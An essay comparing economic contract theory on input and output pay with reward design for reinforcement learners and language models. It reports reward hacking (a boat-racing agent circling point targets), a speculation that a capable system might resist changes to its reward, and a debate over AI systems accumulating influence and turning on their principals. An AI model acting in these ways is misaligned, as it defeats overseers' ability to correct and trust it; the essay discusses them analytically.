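# Risk aversion as the reason to pay for inputs, and what is left of it for learning systems

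## Paying people and rewarding learning systems

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot fully observe. The principal and agent might be an employer and an employee, or a client and a lawyer. Much of the theory concerns what the pay should depend on. It can depend on what the agent does, such as the hours, the effort and the steps taken (input pay), or on the result (output pay). Results depend partly on luck, and most people dislike an income that varies with luck. Economists have long used that dislike to explain why so many jobs pay a salary.

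In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives numerical scores and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers who train systems this way face a similar choice, because they can score either the result or the conduct that led to it. The usual training objective includes no penalty for risk, so it is unclear how much of the economists' advice applies.

### A typing job

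In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) had about three thousand people on Prolific, a marketplace for short online tasks, type out handwritten text for five minutes. Everyone received a dollar for taking the job. For additional pay, most chose between three cents for each correctly typed sentence and a fixed sum, which Herbst set at random between ten cents and $1.75.

The three cents per sentence is output pay. The fixed sum is crude input pay, since it pays for five minutes at the keyboard whatever the typist produces. *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk* (Autor, 2003), a lecture note for labour economists, gives the limiting case, in which the firm pays the worker for sitting at a desk. A more precise form of input pay would reward the typist for checking each line against the original, but the client would then have to watch.

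Contract theory starts from hidden actions, such as how carefully the typist reads. In the model in Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the agent chooses an effort e, which costs the agent c(e) and which the principal cannot see. The result is x = e + ε, where ε is whatever the agent does not control. In the typing job, that might be a page of illegible handwriting or a mistake in the client's count. The principal pays s(x), which can depend on the result but not on e, and keeps x − s(x).

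If s(x) is the same for every x, the typist gains nothing by taking care. Economists call the resulting drop in effort moral hazard. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper to the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, it arises only when the two sides' interests conflict and the principal cannot observe everything the agent does. If either condition were missing, a fixed salary would do no harm. It did a little harm in the typing job, where Herbst estimates that fixed pay lowered the value of a typist's output by 6.4 percent of the average. The loss might have been larger if Prolific did not let clients reject bad work, because the risk of rejection gives even a typist on fixed pay a reason to meet some minimum standard.

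### The case for a fixed wage

Risk aversion can explain why a client would offer pay that makes people work less. Consider a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of $50. Someone who would rather have a sure $45 than the flip is risk-averse. If the smallest sure sum that person would take instead is $40, the risk premium is $10, the extra amount the flip must pay on average to be as attractive as the sure sum. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the flip and a sure $50, and would still be indifferent if heads paid $1,100 and tails cost $1,000, because the average would still be $50.

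Suppose a typist on piece rates averages $8 an hour, earning more in some hours than others, and would accept a guaranteed $7 instead. A client who employs hundreds of typists is barely affected by any one typist's luck. The client can offer a flat $7.50 an hour, and both sides gain as long as the value of the typist's output falls by less than the fifty cents saved. The fixed wage is a form of insurance provided by the employer. Herbst illustrates this by asking what people would pay for a policy that covered restaurant servers when a customer leaves no tip, or lawyers when they lose a case.

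Herbst estimates that 61 percent of the typists would have paid a premium for a fixed wage. This suggests that some people would pay for the insurance a fixed wage provides even when only a few cents are at stake. But the estimate doesn't measure risk aversion alone, because a fixed wage also appeals to people who would like to slow down.

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) describes the standard view that output pay shifts risk onto the employee, so the employer has to pay higher wages to compensate. This is a problem only if the employee is risk-averse. Holmström shows that if the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can in effect rent out the job. The agent pays a fixed fee, keeps everything the work brings in, and chooses the best level of effort without supervision. Autor concludes that output pay is ideal for a risk-neutral agent, at least in this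 simple model, where random noise is the only flaw in the measure of output.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner is risk-neutral in this sense because of how its designers state its objective. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's control program is the agent. At each step it observes a state (whether the battery is high or low) and selects an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. It then receives a single number as its reward, +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts this policy.

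Training aims to maximise the expected return. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, and the learner should find the policy with the highest average G. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis proposes that maximising such an expected sum captures all of what we mean by goals and purposes.

The objective is risk-neutral because it depends only on the expected reward, not on its spread. The robot with a low battery is an example, using made-up numbers where the textbook has symbols. Waiting brings one can for certain, for a reward of 1. Searching brings two cans with probability 0.8 and a flat battery, with a reward of −3, with probability 0.2. The expected reward of searching is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, the same as for waiting. Counting that one step alone, the objective gives no reason to choose one action over the other, although waiting is safe and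 searching ends in a rescue one time in five.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the same description. The policy is the model, and the action is its response y to a prompt x. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard objective as the expected value of the reward r(x, y) over prompts and responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes how this reward typically works: the model receives one number for the whole response once it is complete, and zero at every earlier step. In terms of the typing job, this is output pay. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, to keep the text fluent and varied. That penalty can be read as a small element of input pay, because it depends on how the model writes and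 not on how good the answer is.

Researchers who want a learner to avoid risk usually write the aversion into the objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this work back to Howard and Matheson in 1972 and extends it to language models. Researchers may also use a risk-averse objective to improve learning rather than for caution. *RiskPO* (2025) replaces the usual average with such an objective and reports that language models then learn from fewer samples and solve harder reasoning problems. Some algorithms also come to avoid risk as a side effect of how they learn, even though the objective contains no term for it.

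### What to achieve, not how

Sutton and Barto advise designers that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If the designer also rewards it for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, the program may find ways to capture pieces while losing the game.

Sutton and Barto are recommending output pay here, and their reason is distortion, not luck. The agent can raise a count of captured pieces through actions that do not raise what the principal values. They would still use what designers know about good chess, but in the program's starting policy or its initial estimates of how good each position is.

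Autor's lecture note and the textbook both favour output pay for a risk-neutral agent, but for different reasons. In the economic model, the only objection to output pay is that it exposes the agent to risk, which a risk-neutral agent doesn't mind. The textbook favours it because rewards for intermediate steps invite the wrong behaviour, and that argument would apply equally to a risk-averse employee.

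The textbook's own examples follow its rule only loosely. For a robot arm that picks up and places objects, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for each object placed and a small negative reward at every moment for jerky motion. The penalty seems to reward the arm for how it moves rather than for what it achieves. A designer can fairly count smooth motion as part of the goal, but then the distinction between a result and a way of reaching it depends on how the designer describes the task.

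### How a reward differs from a wage

A learner's reward serves a different purpose from a wage, so the theory of wages does not carry over whole. A wage has to motivate a typist who already knows how to type and would rather be doing something else, so it must outweigh the typist's cost of effort, c(e). A learner has no such private cost unless a designer writes one in. Its reward provides information about which actions are good, and this information shapes its policy. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes the related point that human agents arrive with preferences of their own, so a principal has to give them a reason to put the principal's interests first, whereas the designer of an AI system sets its goal.

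A learner also cannot turn the job down. In Holmström's model, the principal must offer a contract at least as good as whatever the agent could get elsewhere, so the principal has to compensate the agent for risk and effort. A typist who finds three cents a sentence too risky can take other work, so the client has to raise the rate. A learner has no other work to take, so even if somebody built one that was averse to risk, no one would have to raise its reward to compensate. The aversion would instead affect the actions it chose. A can-collecting robot, for example, might wait when it ought to search.

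People do not bargain with a machine over its reward function as the parties to a contract bargain over terms. As a possible exception, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a capable enough system might resist a change to its original reward, and that its designers might then have to "buy out" that reward, much as a firm pays an employee to accept a new contract.

The usual reason for risk aversion in people is that money buys things and the first things matter most, so losing the rent hurts more than a windfall of the same size pleases. A learning system does not consume its reward, which is used only in a calculation that updates the policy. For the same reason, a larger reward costs the designer nothing. The designer keeps all of the output x, whereas the principal in Holmström's model keeps x − s(x), the output minus the agent's pay. Computing time and the labour of judging results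 cost money, and noisy rewards add to both because training then needs more samples, but neither cost depends on whether a success counts for 1 or for 100.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows how little the level of the reward can matter. In a task that runs on without end, they multiply each reward by a factor γ, which is below one, for every step of delay. Adding a constant c to every reward then raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), whatever the policy. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, every value rises by 10 and the ranking of policies does not change. An employer who adds a dollar to every hour's wage may also leave the incentive to work unchanged, but the raise costs the employer a dollar an hour and buys the worker's willingness to stay.

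Changing the level of the rewards can do harm. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly can give it −1 for every step until it escapes. If the designer adds 2 to each of those rewards, the change costs no money but ruins the training, because every step inside now earns +1 and the best policy is never to leave.

Penalties are also easier to impose on a learning system than on an employee. Most employers cannot reduce a typist's pay below zero or charge an entry fee for the job, a restriction that economists call limited liability. No such limit prevents the can-collecting robot from receiving its reward of −3.

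Two of the principal's problems do carry over to learning systems. The first is imperfect measurement. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who retell the case, compare the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons rewards are wrong, and many of them match. Nobody can think of every contingency, careful drafting is expensive, and some of what matters can't be verified or can't be expressed in a form the system can learn from. They conclude that errors in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable.

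The designer may also not know the best action. Prendergast describes a construction company that pays its project manager in Canada a salary with a small bonus, but ties its manager's pay in Armenia to the project's profit. Headquarters can check that the Canadian project is managed well because it knows how to do business there, but it doesn't know what to check in Armenia. Someone training a chess program to play better than any person likewise doesn't know what to check. Prendergast's formal model assumes risk-neutral agents, so the argument doesn't depend on risk aversion.

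With other advice from the same literature, it is harder to tell whether it depends on risk aversion. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recommends that pay in high-risk industries lean towards a fixed salary. It also explains that a fixed salary might be better for teachers, because bonuses for test scores could draw their time away from creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure. The first argument depends on the employee's aversion to risk, but the second would hold even for a teacher who did not mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who gave the teacher example in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, thought that the theory of risk and incentives had not explained why fixed wages are so common. Someone who designs rewards for a risk-neutral learner can use the teacher argument but not the other, and so needs to know which of the literature's remaining advice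 about pay economists derived from risk aversion.

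## How risk aversion makes input pay worth its cost

Economists can check which parts of that advice depend on risk aversion by using a model in which a single number, r, measures the agent's dislike of risk. If a conclusion disappears when r is zero, it depended on risk aversion. The model below is the linear one from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, reduced to a single task. Pay is a salary plus a share of output, as in *Incentives Between Firms and Within*.

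### The linear model

The agent chooses an effort e, which costs the agent ce²/2. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and the number c sets how quickly that cost rises. Output is x = e + ε, where ε is luck. Luck averages zero and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance σ². The principal pays

w = s + bx,

where s is a salary and b is the piece rate. If b = 0 the agent is on a plain salary, and if b = 1 the agent keeps every extra unit of output.

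For a given effort, pay averages s + be and has variance b²σ². The model gives the agent the utility function −exp(−rz), where z is pay minus the cost of effort. Economists like this function because, when income follows the bell curve, the agent values it at exactly its average minus r/2 times its variance. The risk premium is therefore rb²σ²/2, and the whole contract is worth

s + be − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

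to the agent. For a sense of scale, someone who would take a sure $40 in place of a coin flip for $100 has an r of about 0.008 per dollar.

The risk premium grows with the square of the piece rate, b. At b = 0.1 it is a hundredth of what it is at b = 1, so a little output pay requires only a very small premium. Equal increases in b add more to the premium as b approaches 1.

The agent adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That unit earns b and costs ce, so the agent chooses e = b/c. Neither the salary nor the amount of luck affects this choice.

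The principal keeps e − s − be on average. The contract must also be worth at least as much to the agent as other work, which this example puts at zero. The principal sets the salary so that the contract is worth exactly zero, and is left with

e − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

The agent faces the risk, but the principal pays for it. Substituting e = b/c and maximising over b gives the best piece rate:

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

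At that rate the surplus, which is what the two sides gain from the job between them, is b/(2c).

The best piece rate falls as the agent becomes more risk-averse or output becomes noisier. It also falls as c rises, because an agent whose cost of effort rises steeply responds little to incentives, so the same exposure to risk produces less effort. Economists have tested the prediction about noise most, and Prendergast reports that the data suggest the opposite.

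### A worked example

Let c = 1, σ² = 4 and r = 0.5. Then rcσ² = 2, the best piece rate is 1/3, and the agent's effort is 1/3. Average output is also 1/3. After the principal covers an effort cost of 1/18 and a risk premium of 1/9, the surplus is 1/6.

Suppose the principal can watch the agent work. The principal can then pay a fixed 1/2 if the agent supplies an effort of 1, and nothing otherwise. Pay no longer depends on luck, so there is no premium. The 1/2 exactly covers the agent's cost of effort, and the surplus is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

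Observing the input is therefore worth 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and the principal should be willing to spend up to that much on supervision. The saved risk premium contributes only 1/9, and the other 2/9 comes from harder work. The principal had kept the piece rate low to limit the premium, so the agent worked only a third as hard as would have been best.

Raising the piece rate would not have solved the problem. At b = 1 the agent would have supplied the full effort of 1, but the risk premium would also have been 1, leaving the two sides with a combined loss of 1/2.

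With r = 0, the same formula gives b = 1. The agent supplies an effort of 1, there is no risk premium, and the surplus is 1/2 even though no one observes effort. In general, observing effort is worth rσ²/(2(1 + rcσ²)), which is zero when r = 0, however noisy the output is. A principal in this model should therefore not pay to supervise a risk-neutral agent.

The formula for b never reaches zero, so the model as it stands explains weak output pay better than it explains a plain salary. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* shows how a plain salary can be the best choice. In the example, the first bit of effort costs the agent almost nothing, so a tiny piece rate gets some work done. If even the first bit is unpleasant, a small piece rate achieves nothing, and the principal must impose a substantial risk before the agent does any extra work. Suppose effort costs e/2 + e²/2, with the other numbers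 as before. Every piece rate high enough to have an effect then leaves the principal and the risk-averse agent worse off in total, so the best b is zero. A risk-neutral agent should still have b = 1.

### Why pay is a straight line

The value of 1/3 assumes that pay is linear in output. Without that restriction, and if luck follows a bell curve, a principal could do almost as well as if effort were visible, even with a risk-averse agent. Holmström explains the scheme, which James Mirrlees found in the 1970s. The principal pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cut-off, and imposes a severe punishment if it does. A hard-working agent almost never produces so little, so output below the cut-off is overwhelming evidence of slacking. By lowering the cut-off and making the punishment harsher, the principal can get as close as desired to the surplus of 1/2.

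Holmström calls this scheme extremely unrealistic, and his 1987 work with Paul Milgrom suggested why real contracts don't look like it. In their model, the agent watches results come in and adjusts along the way. A salesperson who has already met the monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, may hold back sales to get a head start on next month's bonus. If pay rises in a straight line with sales, one more sale earns the same amount at any point in the month, so the salesperson gains nothing by shifting it. Holmström and Milgrom proved that, under the exponential utility function above, the best contract for such an agent is linear in the total. They recommended the model mainly for piece rates and commissions over a short period, such as a month or a quarter.

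### What a second signal is worth

Supervision is rarely all or nothing. A client might glance at a typist's screen now and then, or look at how other typists fared with the same pages. The informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979, identifies which of these extra signals belong in the contract. A signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what output x already carries. In symbols, y is useless when the joint probability of x and y given effort splits into

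f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x),

because once x is known, y has the same distribution whatever the agent did.

Holmström illustrates this with insurance against break-ins. Suppose a householder's care makes a break-in less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about the householder's care, but the size of the loss adds nothing to that evidence. The best policy therefore charges a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest of the loss.

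In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considered a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average. In his numerical example, a client who could see this effort would pay a flat 1/4 and get an effort of 1, while a client who sees only the running time x pays (1/4 + x/2)² and gets an effort of 1/2. He then supposed that the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't control. If the client can find out which part failed, the contract should pay more for the same running time when the failed part was outside the repairman's control.

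The repairman's case shows that a signal can be useful even if the agent can't influence it, because information about luck makes output a better measure of effort. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Nobel Prize, 2016) applies this to chief executives. If pay follows the firm's share price alone, managers gain or lose with the whole economy, so it is better to base pay on how the share price compares with those of similar firms. Economists call this relative performance pay.

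In the worked example, suppose that three quarters of the variance in a typist's output comes from the difficulty of the pages, and that the client can tell how difficult they are from the average count of many other typists on the same pages. The client can subtract the effect of difficulty before applying the piece rate, which cuts the remaining variance from 4 to 1. The best piece rate then rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and the surplus rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

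| r | Variance left in the measure | Piece rate | Effort | Risk premium | Surplus | Gain from observing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In this example, the client uses the better measure to raise the piece rate until the typist's risk premium returns to its earlier level, so the whole gain of 1/6 comes from extra effort. The comparison also halves what the client would pay for full supervision, from 1/3 to 1/6, because information about luck partly replaces information about effort.

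A rough measure of effort can achieve the same result. Suppose an inspector reports e plus an error that is independent of the typist's luck and has a variance of 4/3. The best contract weights each measure by its precision, paying 1/2 per unit of effort in the inspector's report and 1/6 per unit of output. Because the two errors partly cancel, the combined measure has a variance of 1, and the surplus is again 1/3. This contract is mostly input pay, even though the inspector is often wrong.

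When the typist is not averse to risk (r = 0), the comparison with other typists and the inspector's report are worth nothing. The typist already works as hard as is worthwhile, and an accurate measure would only smooth an income whose ups and downs the typist doesn't mind. Engineers who train reinforcement learners often subtract a similar comparison, called a baseline, from the reward, but they do it so that training needs fewer samples.

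According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the principle as the most robust result in the literature on moral hazard. But the principle establishes only that an informative signal has some value, assuming it costs nothing to obtain and use. If the inspector's error had a variance of 100, the report would still be informative, but it would raise the surplus by only about 0.004. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gains from a more precise measure fall towards zero as the agency problem weakens, which might justify letting executives' pay depend partly on luck.

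Filtering luck out of pay can also do harm. Holmström advises against fully removing the effect of the oil price from oil executives' pay, because they should take the price into account when they invest. Basing pay on comparisons between people who work together gives them a reason not to help one another. These objections concern where people direct their effort, and they hold even if people aren't risk averse.

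### Selling the job to the agent

In the table row with r = 0 and σ² = 4, the salary is −1/2, so the agent pays the principal 1/2 for the job and then keeps all the output. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that no contract does better than one of this kind when the agent is risk-neutral. Their proof doesn't require linear relationships or normal distributions.

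The argument starts with any contract, even one that depends on the agent's actions and the exact state of the world. Under that contract, the principal's share of output has some average, k. A new contract replaces it, in which the agent pays the principal k and keeps the rest. The principal now receives k for certain, which is at least as good as a gamble with an average of k. A risk-neutral agent is no worse off, because he could work exactly as before and earn the same on average. If another way of working earns more, he can switch and keep the gain. The new contract depends only on output, so the principal has no use for information about what the agent did.

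Harris and Raviv found only one case besides risk neutrality in which monitoring has no benefit, which is when the principal can work out the action afterwards from the output and the state of the world. Otherwise the principal can gain from observing a risk-averse agent. Holmström made his agents risk-averse in his 1979 paper because risk-neutral agents would have left him no problem to solve.

The argument requires an agent who can hand over k even when the work goes badly, and output that the principal can measure and transfer. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* points out that when the principal's benefit is hard to observe, there can be an incentive problem without any risk aversion. Distorted measures are one form of this problem.

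### When the agent cannot pay

Most job seekers can't afford to buy the job, so limited liability often rules out such a sale. In a simple example, a risk-neutral agent has no savings and cannot be paid less than zero. Careful work costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds.

The principal pays nothing for failure and a bonus B for success. The agent will take care if 0.8B − 10 is at least 0.4B, so the bonus has to be 25. The agent then receives 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average, for effort that costs 10. A principal who could observe the effort would pay 10 for it. Input pay therefore saves 10 here, even though nobody is averse to risk.

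The agent's extra 10 is an agency rent, meaning pay beyond what is needed to make the job worth taking. The rent is 10 because an agent who slacked would still succeed four times in ten and collect 0.4 × 25 = 10 on average, so taking care must leave the agent at least 10 better off than not working at all.

Without the floor, the principal could charge an entry fee of 10 and keep the bonus at 25. The agent would end up with 15 after a success and −10 after a failure, which averages 10. The agent would have the same incentive to take care but would earn no rent. With the floor, competition for the job doesn't remove the rent, because the only way to underbid without weakening the incentive is to offer an entry fee, which rival agents can't afford.

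The principal may respond by giving up on effort that is worth having. Suppose success is worth 40. Care adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 to average output at a cost of 10, so it is worth taking. But the principal earns an average of 32 − 20 = 12 by paying the bonus, and 16 by paying nothing and accepting a careless agent. The principal will therefore let the agent slack unless success is worth more than 50.

Rough supervision is now valuable, as it wasn't for the risk-neutral agent in the linear model. Suppose an inspector catches a slacking agent half the time and never accuses a careful one, and the principal withholds the bonus from anyone caught. Slacking then pays only 0.2B, so a bonus of about 16.7 is enough, and average pay falls from 20 to about 13.3. The floor under pay rules out fines, which would make inspection almost unnecessary. Holmström noted in 1979 that if an inspection reveals the action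 exactly and penalties can be large, even a tiny chance of inspection is enough. For example, a fine of 2,000 with a 1 percent chance of inspection costs a slacking agent 20 on average, more than the 10 saved by slacking.

Sappington, in *Limited Liability Contracts*, analysed a risk-neutral agent who learns how hard the job is after signing the contract but before starting work. In his example, conditions are equally likely to be bad or good, and producing x costs the agent x² in bad conditions and x²/4 in good ones. The best output is 1/2 in bad conditions and 2 in good ones, which gives an average surplus of 5/8. If the principal sells the job to the agent for 5/8, the agent breaks even on average but loses 3/8 when conditions are bad.

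An agent with the right to walk away would do so in bad conditions, and the sale would fail. The principal could instead pay for each level of output separately, but an agent in good conditions could then pretend that conditions were bad, produce 1/2 at little cost and keep the difference of 3/16. Sappington showed that the principal does best by asking for 2/7 instead of 1/2 in bad conditions, because the agent then gains less by pretending. The principal's profit falls from 0.625 to about 0.571. The agent gains only about 0.031 of this, and the rest goes to neither of them.

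Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, treat insurance for risk-averse agents and the rents of risk-neutral ones as separate problems. They trace the second partly to Robert Innes (1990), who studied managers who borrow from investors. In that setting, the best contract under limited liability resembles a loan, in which the investors take everything up to a fixed repayment and the manager keeps the rest. This is as close as the contract can get to selling the firm to a manager who lacks the money to buy it.

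In the model of Martimort and colleagues, the agent chooses the probability of success e at a cost ψ(e). The bonus must equal the marginal cost ψ′(e), so the agent's rent is eψ′(e) − ψ(e), the expected bonus minus the cost of effort. If the cost is proportional to e², the rent equals the cost, and the principal pays twice the agent's cost of effort, as in the example with 20 and 10. The rent depends on how much harder each further improvement is and on the agent's inability to pay, not on risk aversion.

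Limited liability is therefore a reason to pay for inputs even when the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0). Economists who say that a risk-neutral agent needs no monitoring are assuming that the agent has enough money to buy the job.

### Rewards that cost nothing

A reinforcement learner has no money, yet the rent doesn't arise when someone trains it. Suppose a learner faces the same project, and its designer scores a success 25 and a failure 0. Careful conduct earns 20 on average and careless conduct 10. If the designer subtracts 20 from both scores, a success earns 5 and a failure −20, and the averages become 0 and −10. Careful conduct still earns 10 more on average, so the ranking of the two policies doesn't change.

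The second scheme would fine an employee for failure, and an employee with no money could not pay. The designer can impose the fine on a learner but gains nothing from it, because neither scheme costs the designer any money, whereas the employer's 10 was a real loss because the agent could spend it.

The employee needed a gap of 10 to make up for the effort of taking care. For a learner, scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure are enough, because careful conduct averages 0.8 and careless conduct 0.4. If the designer penalizes effort, such as computing time, they can raise the score for success enough to outweigh the penalty.

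The saving of 10 that justified watching the employee has no counterpart in training, and neither the risk premium nor the agency rent gives a designer a reason to score a learner's conduct. A designer might still want to score it because it carries information that the result lacks, or because the result is a distorted measure.

### The dispute over agency rents and AI

Some writers have used agency rents to predict what happens when people delegate work to AI systems that are already trained. The dispute began when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two ways machine learning could end in disaster. In the first, society becomes very good at achieving what it can measure and slowly loses sight of what it wants. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

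In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano was in effect predicting enormous agency rents. Hanson thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the work agents do. If AI systems deliver twice as much value, people might also lose twice as much to agency problems, but they would still be better off. He found no support in the literature for losses so large that people end up worse off than before. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong quotes Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom. Hanson saw no obvious reason to think the child does worse, on average, by choosing a more capable agent.

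Stuart Armstrong objected that the economic models assume somebody can enforce the contract, which might not be true of very capable AI systems. A reader commenting on *And the AI would have got away with it too if* argued that Hanson's argument is about how dangerous AI agents are on average, whereas Christiano's worry might come true if a single powerful agent turned against its principal.

Carlier and Davidson reviewed the argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and asked Christiano whether his scenario needs unusually large rents. He didn't think so, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them, and come to hold more influence over the future than people do. The harm would come from what they did with that influence. Economic models estimate the size of a rent but not how the agent will use it. On this reading, Hanson may be right about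 the size of rents without having answered Christiano.

The first version of the review claimed that agents will inevitably extract some rents. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that agents may earn none in a standard model with diverging interests and imperfect monitoring. The linear model is an example, because the principal sets the salary so that the agent gains nothing from taking the job. After Dai's comment, Carlier and Davidson claimed only that the literature is consistent with AI systems earning rents.

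Carlier and Davidson were sceptical that existing models could settle much more. Most of the models give the principal a complete list of what the agent can do, so they assume away the case where an AI system does something harmful that nobody had thought of. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson had already remarked, in the comments on his own post, that such models exist and don't show huge extra rents, but two papers are thin evidence either way. The results are also sensitive to details. In the example above, allowing an entry fee of 10 eliminates the whole rent.

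Carlier and Davidson did not think it mattered much that AI systems receive no wages. They suggested replacing the wage in the models with something else the system can use, such as computing power. That seems reasonable for a system that controls a budget and can carry some of it over to later tasks. It doesn't fit a training reward, which a learner cannot save or spend. They also noted in their review that a system would have trouble keeping a rent for later if its owner switches it off after each task.

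## Reasons for input or output pay that do not depend on risk

Economists have also built models in which a risk-neutral agent with plenty of money should still be paid something other than a full share of measured output. In some models, the principal cannot reward what it values and must reward a distorted measure instead, which favours weaker incentives or input pay. In others, the agent knows better than the principal what needs to be done, which favours output pay. A designer who trains a learner faces both problems, but not all of these remedies work on a learner.

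### Paying for the wrong thing

Sears, the American retailer, paid the mechanics in its car repair shops based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and California officials prepared to close the business across the state. Sears abolished the plan in 1992. *Incentives Between Firms and Within*, a survey by the economist Robert Gibbons, uses the case to introduce a model of distorted measures.

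The model extends the linear one to two kinds of effort. A mechanic puts effort a₁ into necessary repairs and a₂ into selling unnecessary ones, at a cost of a₁²/2 + a₂²/2. The true value of the work is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ plus luck. Nobody can write an enforceable contract on y, so the shop can only pay s + bp, where p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ plus noise is a measure such as billings. Each f is the value of a unit of that kind of effort, and each g is its weight in the measure.

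The mechanic raises each effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Write f·g for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in p. Gibbons assumes a risk-neutral agent, but it is easy to put the risk premium back in. The surplus is then

b(f·g) − b²(g·g)/2 − rb²σ²/2,

and the best piece rate is

b = f·g / (g·g + rσ²).

This reduces to the earlier 1/(1 + rσ²) when there is one kind of effort and the measure is accurate. But b can fall well below 1 with two kinds of effort, even when r is zero.

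Suppose a unit of effort on necessary repairs adds 1 to value and 1 to billings, while a unit spent on selling unnecessary repairs adds nothing to value and 2 to billings. Then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), so the best piece rate for a risk-neutral mechanic is b = 1/5. The mechanic puts 0.2 into necessary repairs and 0.4 into selling unnecessary ones. The work is worth 0.2 and the effort cost is 0.1, so the surplus is 0.1. At b = 1 the mechanic would work much harder, mostly at selling unnecessary repairs, and the surplus would be −1.5.

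If the shop could see which repairs were necessary and pay for those alone, the surplus would be 0.5. Observing the input is therefore worth 0.4, even though the mechanic is indifferent to risk. Selling the job to the mechanic would solve the problem only if the mechanic received the true value y, but billings are all anyone can measure. If the mechanic is risk-averse, with r = 0.5 and σ² = 4, the piece rate falls to 1/7 and the surplus drops slightly, to about 0.07.

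The best piece rate for a risk-neutral agent depends on scale and alignment. If the shop counted billings in cents instead of dollars, the rate b would fall by a factor of a hundred and nothing else would change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between f and g. The contract achieves a share of the possible surplus equal to the square of that cosine, which is 1/5 here. According to Gibbons, George Baker used this model to correct the common belief that a measure is good if it correlates closely with true value. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long-run work that the share price reflects.

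The choice between measures therefore depends heavily on risk aversion. Suppose the shop could replace billings, which it records without error, with a perfectly aligned but very noisy measure, g = (1, 0) with a variance of 100. For a mechanic with r = 0.5, the noisy measure yields a surplus of about 0.01, so the shop does better with billings, which yield 0.1. For a risk-neutral mechanic, the noisy measure yields the full 0.5. A principal with a risk-neutral agent should accept a great deal of noise to avoid distortion.

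### When one task displaces another

The harm in the Sears example comes from wasted effort. Unnecessary repairs don't make necessary ones harder, but they take effort that the shop has to pay the mechanic for. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* studies agents whose tasks compete for their attention, and finds that a risk-neutral agent should sometimes receive no output pay.

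Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no such care is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives him a reason to move all his time to finishing early, so the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this is why punctuality bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but rare in home remodelling.

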